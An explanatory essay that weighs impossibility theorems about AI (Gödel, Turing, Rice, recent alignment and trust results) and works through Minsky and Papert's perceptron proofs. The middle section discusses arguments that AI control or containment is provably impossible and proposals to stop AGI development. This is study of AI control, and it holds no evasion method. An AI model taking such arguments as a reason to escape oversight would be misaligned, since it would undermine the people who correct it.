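# How formal impossibility arguments about AI have fared when tested over time

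## What an impossibility theorem about machines says

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system of a defined class can do a defined task to a defined standard. Logicians proved the most famous ones about mechanical reasoning in the 1930s, and people have used such theorems in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s. Some of these arguments conclude that AI will stay weak. Critics of early neural networks based this conclusion on theorems about a device called the perceptron, and the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that human minds are not machines. Other arguments conclude that nobody can prove an AI system safe or stop it from making things up. Both kinds of argument have appeared in funding decisions, best-selling books and debates on regulation.

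In *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), King's College London announced research arguing that "perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as people want. In the paper behind the announcement, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) start from two results that mathematicians accept: Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. They conclude that "any sufficiently expressive formal AI system" will behave in ways nobody can fully predict, and that attempts to force alignment are therefore futile. They would rather have many AI systems with different goals keep one another in check.

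The argument combines a theorem with a linking premise, the unproved claim that the theorem's definitions describe real AI systems and what people need from them. Here the linking premise is implicit in the words "sufficiently expressive". It requires that an advanced AI be the sort of object Gödel and Turing reasoned about, and that people want alignment to be guaranteed without exception, which is what "perfect" means. Mathematics cannot settle either point. The paper also reports experiments, ten staged ethical debates among language models that produced 1,029 comments, but they measured how easily the models' opinions shift and do not test either point.

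Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay for software professionals, blames headline writers for dropping the conditions of three theorems about language models. One is by Hector Zenil, who is also the senior author of the alignment paper. Zenil proved that a model degrades if it trains repeatedly on its own output while the share of fresh data shrinks to nothing. The theorem does not cover a system that learns from some outside check, such as a game with a winner or a program that tests code. A blog post presented it as a proof that AI cannot improve itself, although Zenil had written that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common this pattern is, and the alignment paper is a counterexample, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues wrote that their research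 "proves" the impossibility, while the university's press office wrote that it "argues" for it.

### The four things a theorem fixes

Every impossibility theorem specifies a class of systems, a task, a standard of success and the resources allowed. A guessing game shows how these theorems work. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 16, and a player has to identify it with three yes-or-no questions. No player can be certain of succeeding, however clever the player or fast the computer used. Three answers can come in only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, so at least two of the sixteen numbers must produce the same pattern, and the player cannot tell those two apart.

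The class of systems is players who ask yes-or-no questions. The task is to find a number between 1 and 16, the standard is certainty, and the resource is three questions. Changing any one of them removes the result:

- Class: let the player ask questions with three possible answers. There are now 27 patterns, more than enough.
- Task: pick the number from 1 to 8 instead.
- Standard: accept a player who is right half the time. Three questions narrow the field to two numbers, and a coin toss does the rest.
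- Resources: allow a fourth question, which gives 16 patterns.

A relaxation weakens the demand or widens the class of systems so that the theorem no longer applies. The original theorem is still true, and anyone who must win the three-question game should accept it.

The easiest part of a real impossibility theorem to misread is often which task is impossible. The University of Cambridge publicised one such theorem with a remark by the mathematician Matthew Colbrook that "AI algorithms can't exist for certain problems". The theorem concerns problems for which an accurate and stable neural network does exist, but no algorithm can construct it. The researchers also propose a theory of the special cases in which an algorithm can construct one.

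### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules from which a machine can list every provable statement. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a version in which any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication provide enough arithmetic.

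Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers so that arithmetic could describe proofs. For a given system F, he then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. To show that F does not prove the negation of G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Rosser modified the sentence so that consistency was enough.

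The second incompleteness theorem applies to systems with a little more arithmetic. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, though someone working outside the system may be able to prove it.

The incompleteness theorem needs each of its conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. Taking all the truths of arithmetic as axioms also gives a complete system, but no machine can list those axioms. Some theories with less arithmetic are also complete. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed this for the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later showed it for the elementary theory of the real numbers and for Euclidean geometry. A program can decide every statement in those theories. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics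 can ever be complete, which is a fair summary of the theorem's importance but too broad if taken literally.

Gödel's theorem is about proof in a particular system, so it is a worse misreading to say that he found truths nobody can ever prove. Any statement that one system fails to prove is trivially provable in another that adds it as an axiom. *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven* (Bischoff, 2026) gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, which concerns whether there is a size of infinity between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians could settle it by adopting another axiom, but it is hard to find one that deserves belief.

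### Turing machines and the halting problem

To prove that no machine can do something, Turing first needed to define a machine. The machine he described in 1936 has a head that moves along a tape of squares, each holding a symbol. At each step the head reads a square, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right and goes into a new state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* explains that the current state, the symbol on the square and a fixed table of instructions completely determine what happens next.

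A proof that no Turing machine can compute something "certainly implies that no computer that we could ever build" could compute it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. That step relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines capture everything a mechanical procedure can do. The thesis is a linking premise, since nobody can prove that a formal definition matches an informal idea. It is a very good one, because Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a different definition of computation in the 1930s and all three turned out to be equivalent. An argument that depends on a linking premise can therefore still be strong.

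The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. It is undecidable, which means that no single program answers it correctly for every input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program H that solves the problem. Given any program P and input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a new program D. Given a program P, D asks H what P does when its input is P's own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
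3. Now run D on its own text.
4. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, and H was wrong again.
5. Hence H does not solve the problem after all. Since H could have been any program, no program does.

Turing's argument places no limit on time or memory, so better hardware cannot get around it. Narrowing the task or relaxing the standard is more promising. For most individual programs, it is possible to work out whether they stop, and the proof does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know" when it is stuck. Microsoft researchers built a checker that could prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

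A version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem also follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. If a complete formal system included arithmetic and proved only true statements, a machine could solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until it reached either "program P stops on input x" or its negation. No machine can solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. When a paper cites both Gödel and Turing, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do, the second citation therefore adds less support than it may seem to, because the two results are closely related.

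Advocates of opposite views use the same theorem. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article, presents the halting problem as a refutation of the "technological singularity", on the grounds that machines will never solve every problem. It adds that no AI could fully check another AI's safety. The argument against the singularity assumes that a transformative AI would have to be able to solve every problem. Few forecasts of powerful AI require anything close to that, and no human can do it either.

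Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, are unusually explicit about what their theorem requires. They consider an AI system that may abstain from answering. They call it accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every instance that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

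The proof builds a program out of the AI system itself. This program takes as input another program and a record of the AI's run on it. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "always stops", the constructed program runs the other program and gives a different output. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI is accurate, the constructed program always stops, and people who trust the AI can prove this in a few lines. But if the AI certified the constructed program, running that program on its own text and the record of that verdict would produce an output that differs from itself, which is impossible. So the AI can never certify it.

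Allowing a system to abstain was enough to escape Turing's theorem, but it is not enough here because Panigrahy and Sharan don't count a system as human-level if it misses a single instance. They also prove a similar result for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. They say their result leaves room for systems that meet "more relaxed interpretations" of the three goals. A hospital or a bank choosing software would almost certainly use one of these interpretations.

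### Undecidable, intractable and worst-case

The halting problem is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but it is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A program with a fixed amount of memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever, so a checker could run the program until one of these happens. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so this method can't solve the problem in practice.

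*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* draws the same distinction between limits "in principle" and limits "in practice". A problem is intractable in practice if it can be solved in principle but is believed to need time that grows faster than any polynomial (n², n³ and so on) in the size n of the input. For many famous problems, that belief depends on the conjecture P ≠ NP, whereas Turing's theorem does not depend on any conjecture. P ≠ NP says roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

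The usual illustration is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A Russian-language news report, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"), puts the time needed to try every order at 77 years for twenty cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for thirty. It says the fastest modern computer would take the longer time, but that time corresponds to only about a billion orders a second. Even a machine a billion times faster would need 8.4 million years for thirty cities.

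Those figures are for the crudest possible method, which is to try every order. Good programs rule out most orders without trying them, and can find provably shortest routes through thousands of cities. This is possible because claims of intractability are usually about the worst case, the hardest input a task allows, rather than the inputs that usually occur. Turing's proof also needs only one input that each proposed checker gets wrong, and hardly anyone would write the program D for another purpose. The worst case still matters when someone is searching for an input that breaks a system, as attackers do with security software, because rare inputs should then be expected.

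### Judging an argument afterwards

Judging how an impossibility argument fared involves four separate questions: whether the theorem is correct, whether it described the systems people built, what people claimed beyond it, and what happened. If the theorem is correct but the forecast fails, the mistake is probably in the premise linking them. A forecast that comes true for reasons unrelated to the theorem doesn't support the argument. In the alignment case, the theorems of Gödel and Turing are correct. Whether they describe real AI systems depends on what "sufficiently expressive" covers, and the further claim is that forcing alignment is futile. The paper dates from April 2026, so it is too early to say much about what happened.

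## Three views of what such theorems prove about real AI

People who agree that a theorem is correct can still disagree about how much it should count in decisions about real AI. One view is that theorems are the firmest guidance policymakers can get, because better hardware cannot overturn them. Another is that a theorem alone settles no question outside mathematics. A third, from the sociology of science, is that what people take a theorem to show depends on who has money and allies.

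People who doubt AI's capabilities and people who fear them both cite impossibility theorems, so none of these views belongs to optimists or pessimists about AI. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, from the Faculty of Theology in Lugano, describes a seminar on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book in which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from mathematical limits that AI will never match human intelligence. *The Verification Gap*, a public warning about AI risk, cites theorems including Gödel's and Rice's to argue that absolute control of general-purpose AI is impossible. Rice's theorem of 1953 shows, roughly, that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never doing harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,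 identifies the same theorem as the core of a 2021 argument that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence.

Drawing a conclusion about real AI from such a theorem takes a further premise. Those who doubt AI's abilities have to show that people escape the limit, while those who fear AI have to show that anything short of a guarantee is too dangerous.

### Theorems as the firmest guidance

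A regulation may have to last through several generations of AI systems, and much of what people know about the current one will soon be out of date. Turing's theorem, by contrast, has held since 1936 and applies to computers nobody has built yet. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no tool can check every program against a governance policy, and adds that this limit "is not about the quality of current tools".

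Brcic and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, argue that realistic expectations of AI have to start from its formal limits. They sort the theorems by the mechanism that makes the task impossible:

- Deduction: assuming that the system exists leads to a contradiction, as in Turing's proof about the halting problem.
- Indistinguishability: two situations look the same to the system but need different answers. The guessing game with three questions is a small example. An AI that infers people's wishes from their behaviour has the same trouble if two different sets of wishes would produce the same behaviour.
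- Induction: there are limits on getting from particular cases to a general conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy put a new theorem of their own here, on the unfairness of explanations of AI decisions.
- Tradeoffs: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once.
- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it would take too long.

The mechanism behind an impossibility result indicates what might help. Extra information can resolve indistinguishability, as a fourth question does in the guessing game. A tradeoff requires a decision about priorities. Faster hardware helps only a little with intractability. The only remedy for a deductive result is to ask for something else. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

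They also admit that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. This concession is significant because one of them, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is known for arguing that superintelligent AI is uncontrollable.

Panigrahy and Sharan have a version of their theorem that answers the objection that undecidability does not apply to real computers, which have limited time and memory. For a time limit of T steps, they construct a program that asks the AI whether this very program will stop within T steps, and that stops only if the AI answers "no". If the AI answers "no" with more than a few steps to spare, the program stops in time and the AI was wrong. An AI that never makes a false claim must therefore either use nearly all T steps or say "don't know". People who trust the AI, however, can prove in a few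 lines that the program will not stop in time. A faster computer doesn't help much, because T can be as large as one likes. Retraining the AI to handle this program doesn't help much either, because the same construction applied to the retrained AI yields a new program that causes the same problem.

Some people draw drastic conclusions from this kind of reasoning. *The Control Problem*, a forum essay, compares the search for a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human ability in all areas, to the search for a perpetual-motion machine. Yampolskiy discusses the same comparison in *Ep 233* of the podcast The Great Simplification. According to another forum post, *Designing for perpetual control*, a verified proof that control is impossible "should be enough to divert resources" from research on controlling AGI to stopping its development.

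This would be a reasonable response to a proof whose premises were as secure as the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists have tested those laws on the physical machines they describe, but a theorem about formal systems does not come with that evidence. *The Control Problem* also quotes Yampolskiy's 2021 remark that nobody has published a proof that AGI control is solvable, but most engineering problems lack such a proof before someone solves them.

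*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis with sixteen formal results, is more constructive. It turns each impossibility into a design rule, with a boundary where the limit begins to apply and a penalty for crossing it. For example, one result concerns the mistake of treating several qualities as one, and the matching rule is to evaluate AI systems on several dimensions. The thesis concedes that its approach would look weaker if the only engineering implication of some impossibility results were to avoid the problem entirely. A proof that nobody can control AGI would presumably be such a result.

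### Mathematics alone settles no question outside mathematics

The logician Arnon Avron thinks it is a basic mistake to draw conclusions about minds and machines from pure mathematics. In *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses* (2020), he argues that any such conclusion needs some non-mathematical assumption, usually hidden in a vague word.

Avron's main example is a claim that Gödel made in 1951 and considered mathematically established: either no formal system captures all the mathematics that people can prove, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. The argument for it has three steps:

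1. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formal system proves exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.
2. So for any set of sentences, either the set differs from the set of arithmetical truths, or no formal system proves exactly the sentences in it.
3. Take the set of all sentences that people can prove. Either it differs from the set of truths, or no formal system captures it.

Tarski's theorem establishes the second step, but that step is of little interest as a statement about sets of sentences. The third step is about people, and it works only if "all sentences that people can prove" refers to a definite set. Avron doubts that it does, because mathematicians disagree about which axioms and methods of proof to accept, and they change their minds over time. Mathematics cannot settle whose standards count. Avron thinks this pattern is general and writes that "the more interesting a formulation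 is, the less clear is what it says".

Another hidden assumption is that results about idealised objects carry over to real ones. Gödel imagined a mathematician who lives forever and a machine without practical limits, but the dispute is about real people and real machines. Avron also distinguishes the Church–Turing thesis from a much stronger claim, that Turing machines can compute anything a physical machine could, including a brain. The evidence for the thesis does not support the stronger claim. Arguments about human minds need the stronger claim, but the thesis is probably enough for arguments about AI, since current AI systems are software running on digital computers.

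Avron proposes formalising a disputed argument completely, so that every assumption is explicit. Panigrahy and Sharan partly do this by defining "trusted" and "human-level", so anyone who disagrees with their conclusion can say which definition they think is wrong.

Avron's principle is hard to deny, but it does not justify ignoring impossibility theorems. Engineers calculate what a bridge can carry by combining mathematics with premises about steel that they have good reason to believe. The principle only requires people to state and defend the corresponding premises about AI. It also applies to reassuring proofs, since a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification covers everything that could go wrong.

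### What a theorem shows depends on money and allies

Avron calls the arguments of Lucas and Penrose "proofs for the believers", because they have convinced only people who already accepted the conclusion. Other impossibility theorems have persuaded much of a research field. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) examines how this happens, with the theorems about perceptrons as its main case.

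Olazaran relies on two concepts from the sociologist Harry Collins. Interpretative flexibility means that people can in principle always interpret a scientific result in more than one way. They can question the method behind it, or accept it and deny that it matters. Closure is the process by which a controversy ends with one interpretation accepted. Evidence alone does not bring closure, since each side can go on reinterpreting it. In Olazaran's account, a side wins by gathering resources that its opponents cannot match, such as funding, other research groups, a body of literature and a successful technology. As researchers build on the winning interpretation, the question becomes harder to reopen. Collins compares accepted knowledge to a ship in a bottle, because once the glue has dried, it is hard to believe that the ship was ever a bundle of sticks.

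A proof leaves less room for interpretation than an experiment does. Most of that room is in the linking premise, which requires a judgment about which other machines the theorem applies to. Olazaran finds some room for interpretation in the results that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved about simple perceptrons, and far more in their unproved remarks about more complex networks.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes the "official interpretation" of those results, that neural networks were a dead end, to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach with its own system for allocating resources. Specialists were much more divided. A 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand uses this contrast between the official history and the specialists' debate to examine later commentary on AI.

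Olazaran claims that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of closure and therefore cannot be its cause. That seems too strong, because by Olazaran's own account the controversy reopened in the 1980s when researchers had a technique for training multilayer networks, which is a technical cause. It is more plausible that money and standing affect which linking premises go unchallenged. A policymaker can therefore ask who chose the definitions and whether anyone had the funds to work on the alternatives. These questions apply whoever is citing the theorem, since a company could use the impossibility of guaranteed safety to argue that the law should not demand guarantees, and a campaigner could use it to argue for a ban.

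### Where the views part

Most disagreements between holders of these views come down to five questions.

1. Does the theorem's model match the machines that people build? Panigrahy and Sharan need only assume that the AI is a program, which covers language models and much else. Avron objects that debates about Gödel usually compare the human mind with a fixed machine, although a machine can also learn and forget. A theorem may hold for every version of a learning system, while a later version solves the case that defeated an earlier one.

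2. Does the limit spare people? If not, it is no reason to prefer a person to a machine. Perceptron researchers replied in this way when critics pointed out that their devices were bad at telling odd numbers of dots from even ones, since people cannot do that at a glance either. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that people can solve a case that defeats an AI they trust, but say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. A limit that people share can still matter. If neither people nor machines can fully check an AI system, putting a person in charge of the checking does not remove the problem.

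3. Do worst cases matter? Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an AI subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that the awkward cases might come up in practice. Those cases involve programs that call the AI itself, and a general-purpose AI may well have to check software that does so. Outside an attack, though, little of that software would contradict the AI.

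4. Does anyone need the perfect standard? Regulators approve aircraft and medicines without proof that they will never fail. Yampolskiy thinks that some control of AI may be possible but that partial control is probably insufficient "in most cases". This is most persuasive for failures from which nobody could recover. Even then, a low enough probability of failure might be acceptable, and mathematics cannot determine how low it should be.

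5. If the limit is real, who chooses what to give up? Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions, a system can have at most two of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. Giving up human-level reasoning means that users more often get "don't know" and have to look elsewhere. If the developer gives up accuracy instead, whoever acts on a wrong answer bears the cost. Without trust, someone has to pay for checking. Developers can make this choice through their design decisions, without consulting anyone else. If Olazaran is right about closure, the people with the most money and allies will tend to make it unless a law gives the decision to someone else.

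## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

A perceptron is a device that adds up weighted evidence from fixed feature detectors and compares the sum with a threshold. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the idea in 1958, and perhaps a hundred groups were soon experimenting with such machines as pattern recognisers. The machines generally did well on very simple problems, but their performance deteriorated quickly as the problems got harder. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, tried to find out why by proving which properties of a picture a perceptron can compute at all.

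### The perceptron and its order

The picture is a pattern on a grid of points, the "retina", and each point is either on (1) or off (0). A detector is any rule that outputs 1 or 0 depending on some of the points, such as "points 3 and 7 are both on". With detectors φ₁, φ₂, …, weights a₁, a₂, … and a threshold θ, the perceptron answers "yes" exactly when

a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … > θ.

The book's simplest example is a seesaw with seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Each detector checks whether there is a pebble at one place, and the weights run from −3 at the left end to 3 at the right. With a threshold of 0, the perceptron outputs "yes" when the seesaw will tip to the right. A different task can use different weights and a different threshold, but the detectors stay the same.

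Minsky and Papert had to restrict the detectors, because otherwise one detector could compute the whole answer and the rest of the machine would only pass it on. They write, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". One of their restrictions confines each detector to the points inside a small circle. Another lets a detector depend on points anywhere in the picture, but only on a limited number of them. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one of its detectors depends on, and the order of a property is the lowest order of any perceptron that computes it.

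Order puts no limit on how many detectors there are, how large the weights get or how complicated a rule each detector applies to its few points. A proof that a property has high order therefore rules out a very broad class of machines.

Some properties that seem to require a view of the whole figure have a low order. A figure is convex (has no dents or holes) if the midpoint of any two of its points is also in the figure. A perceptron can test this with a detector for each pair of points that outputs 1 when both points are on and their midpoint is off. It accepts the figure if the total is below 1. Each detector depends on three points, so convexity has order at most 3. Recognising the outline of a complete circle takes order 4.

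### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the property that exactly one of two points is on. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute it directly from the two inputs x and y, with weights a and b and threshold θ. Four conditions would have to hold:

- Neither point is on, so the answer is "no": 0 ≤ θ.
- Only x is on, so the answer is "yes": a > θ.
- Only y is on, so the answer is "yes": b > θ.
- Both are on, so the answer is "no": a + b ≤ θ.

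Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a forerunner of the book, Minsky and Papert (1967) apply the same kind of inequalities to the opposite property, that the two points are equal.

A network with one hidden unit between the inputs and the output can compute exclusive-or. The hidden unit h outputs 1 if x + y > 1.5, which happens only when both points are on. The output unit outputs 1 if x + y − 2h > 0.5. The sum x + y − 2h is 0 when neither point is on, 1 when one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

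Perceptrons of order 1 are the only ones that cannot compute exclusive-or, though the book is often summed up as a proof that no perceptron can. In the book's terms, h is a detector that depends on two points, so the small network is itself a perceptron and exclusive-or has order 2.

### Parity

Exclusive-or is the smallest interesting case of parity, the property that an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on a retina of N points has order N. In other words, at least one detector must depend on every single point. Suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity. The proof then goes as follows:

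1. Rewrite the detectors as masks. A mask is a detector that outputs 1 when all the points in some set are on. Any detector that depends on at most k points equals a weighted sum of masks on at most k points. For example, "x is on and y is off" is x(1 − y) = x − xy, which is the mask for x minus the mask for x and y together.
2. Average the weights. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so rearranging the points never changes the correct answer. For an odd picture, the weighted sum is above θ under every rearrangement, so the average over all rearrangements is above θ too. For an even picture, the average is at most θ. The averaged perceptron therefore also computes parity, and in it all masks of the same size have the same weight.
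3. Count the active masks. If n points are on, the number of masks of size j that output 1 is the number of ways to choose j points out of n. This is n(n − 1)…(n − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in n. The whole weighted sum is then a polynomial in n of degree at most k.
4. Count the crossings. As n rises from 0 to N, the polynomial has to be at or below θ, then above it, then at or below it again, and so on. It crosses the threshold N times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least N.

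With three points, the theorem rules out order 2. After averaging, every single-point mask has the same weight a and every two-point mask has the same weight b. The four conditions are:

- No points on: 0 ≤ θ.
- One point on: a > θ.
- Two points on: 2a + b ≤ θ.
- Three points on: 3a + 3b > θ.

Adding three times the condition for one point to the condition for three points gives 6a + 3b > 4θ. Adding three times the condition for two points to the condition for no points gives 6a + 3b ≤ 4θ. These inequalities cannot both be true. Adding a mask that depends on all three points solves the problem. With a = 1, b = −2, a weight of 4 on the new mask and a threshold of 0.5, the sums for zero, one, two and three points are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

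Parity is difficult for a perceptron because the machine collects all its evidence at once and then adds it up. The 1967 paper contrasts this with a program that goes through the points one at a time and switches between "even" and "odd" at each point that is on. The program needs one bit of memory besides a counter for its current position, however large the retina is. Theorems about today's language models involve a similar contrast between a fixed amount of computation and a step-by-step procedure.

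### Connectedness

A vision system is more likely to need to tell whether a figure is connected than whether a picture has an odd number of dots. A figure is connected if one can get from any point in it to any other through adjacent points of the figure.

If every detector is confined to a small circle, exclusive-or is enough to show that a perceptron cannot compute connectedness. A long figure can be designed with two ways to draw each end, so that it is connected only when exactly one end has been changed. No detector's circle covers both ends, so changing one end adds the same amount to the weighted sum whatever the other end looks like. Each change on its own has to lift the sum above the threshold. Both changes together lift it higher still, so the perceptron accepts a disconnected figure.

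Letting detectors depend on points scattered over the retina does not solve the problem either. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness grows without limit as the retina grows. One of their proofs, in the 1967 paper, uses a grid in which every other row is completely on and the m rows between them are free. The figure is connected exactly when each free row has at least one point on to bridge the gap.

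Averaging over rearrangements within each free row gives a polynomial in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of active points in those rows. Its degree is at most the order k, and it must exceed the threshold exactly when none of these numbers is zero. Let xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))². Then one of the rows is empty when t is 1, 3, …, 2m − 1, and none is empty when t is 0, 2, …, 2m. This substitution gives a polynomial in t that has degree at most 2k and crosses the threshold 2m times, so k is at least m.

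This argument uses space inefficiently, because the rows have to be long enough for xᵢ to take all those values. A 100 by 100 grid has room for only five such free rows, so the argument shows only that the order is at least 5. Minsky and Papert later found better arguments. Their book says that on a 100 by 100 retina with opposite edges joined, so that a line leaving on the right comes back in on the left, recognizing connectedness requires detectors that each depend on "many hundreds of points". Such detectors can hardly be called local. Rosenblatt's group usually chose its detectors at random, but there are so many possible detectors of that size that a modest random selection is very unlikely to include the right ones.

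The book also contains a positive result about connectedness. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) explains that the only topological properties whose order stays bounded as the retina grows are those that depend solely on the figure's Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. A perceptron can compute this number using local detectors that each depend on at most four points. It counts the active points, subtracts the adjacent pairs and adds the two-by-two blocks that are completely on.

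A ring with a dot beside it has two pieces and one hole, so its Euler number is 1, the same as for a single dot. The Euler number therefore can't determine connectedness in general. But if the figures have no holes, it equals the number of pieces, and a perceptron of order 4 can detect whether there is more than one. Doroudi notes in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that this result initially surprised Minsky and Papert. Narrowing the task this way greatly relaxes the requirement, from many hundreds of points per detector to four.

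Connectedness, like parity, is easy for a step-by-step program to compute. The 1967 paper gives a program that scans the picture, traces the boundaries it meets, and needs to store only two positions at a time.

### The size of the weights and the convergence theorem

Even when a perceptron can compute a property in principle, its weights may be too large for any machine to store. In the three-point example, the weights were 1, −2 and 4. Minsky and Papert proved that this doubling is unavoidable when the detectors are masks. For the sums for odd and even pictures to differ by at least 1, the mask that depends on all N points needs a weight with a magnitude of at least 2ᴺ⁻¹, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 points. The perceptron also needs every possible mask, more than a million of them for 20 points.

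By the estimate in the 1967 paper, storing all these weights takes twice as much memory as listing every even picture. A machine like that has hardly learned a general rule about even and odd. But the bound depends on the detectors being masks, and other detectors that cover the whole retina can do much better.

The best-known positive result about perceptrons is the convergence theorem, which concerns their learning rule. The rule goes through examples one at a time and changes the weights only when the perceptron's answer is wrong. If the perceptron wrongly answers "no", the rule adds each detector's output to that detector's weight. If it wrongly answers "yes", the rule subtracts the output instead. The threshold can be treated as one more weight, on a detector that is always on. According to the theorem, if some choice of weights classifies all the examples correctly with some margin,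 the rule will find a correct choice after a finite number of corrections.

Liu gives a short proof that bounds the number of corrections. Treat each example's detector outputs as a vector, and the weights as another vector. Let L be the length of the longest example vector, and let g be the margin by which some correct weight vector of length 1 gets every example right. Each correction moves the current weights at least g further in the direction of the correct ones, so after c corrections their length is at least cg. But the rule only makes a correction when the current weights point the wrong way for that example, so each correction adds at most L² to their squared length. Hence c²g² ≤ cL², so there are at most (L/g)² corrections.

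Minsky and Papert did not dispute this theorem, but they thought people had made too much of it. A real machine has only finitely many settings and could also find the correct weights by trying them all, so what matters is how fast it learns. For parity, it learns very slowly. With masks as detectors, the only picture that changes the largest weight is the one with every point on, and each correction changes that weight by 1. Starting from zero on a retina of 30 points, the rule would need more than 500 million corrections for that picture alone.

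Minsky and Papert wrote that adjusting weights can be practical and valuable when the detectors suit the task, and gave Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example. But they saw little hope in giving a high-order problem to a perceptron whose detectors had not been chosen for it. This is a sensible conclusion from the theorems, but it assumes that the machine cannot learn better detectors for itself.

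### The remark about multilayer machines

One way to get more powerful detectors is to make each a threshold unit that depends on the whole retina. Minsky and Papert called such devices Gamba machines, after A. Gamba, who had built some. In modern terms they are neural networks with one hidden layer.

Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper, published two years before their book, shows that a Gamba machine can easily compute parity. The machine uses N hidden units, one for each point on the retina. Unit 1 outputs 1 if at least one point is on, unit 2 if at least two are on, and so on. The machine then adds up these outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. If n points are on, the first n units output 1, and the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − … is 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even. On a retina of 20 points, 20 hidden units replace more than a million masks, and no weight in the final sum is larger than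 1. The parity theorem, their most famous, still holds because every hidden unit depends on every point, but it is not much of an obstacle for a Gamba machine.

Minsky and Papert suspected that the success with parity was misleading, because parity only involves counting. They conjectured that for connectedness a Gamba machine would need an enormous number of hidden units, approaching the number of closed curves one can draw on the retina. They had no proof. Their averaging method did not work on the weights inside the hidden units, and they admitted about multilayer machines in general that "unfortunately we do not understand them very well".

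The book's last chapter, which Liu quotes at length, includes one provable claim about machines with several layers. A machine with no loops and a limit on the order at each layer can compute only properties of finite order. Suppose each unit below the final sum depends on at most ten units in the layer before it. With three such layers, none of these units can depend on more than 1,000 points of the retina. This limit is serious only if the number of layers is fixed, since a unit in a fourth layer could depend on all 10,000 points of a 100 by 100 retina.

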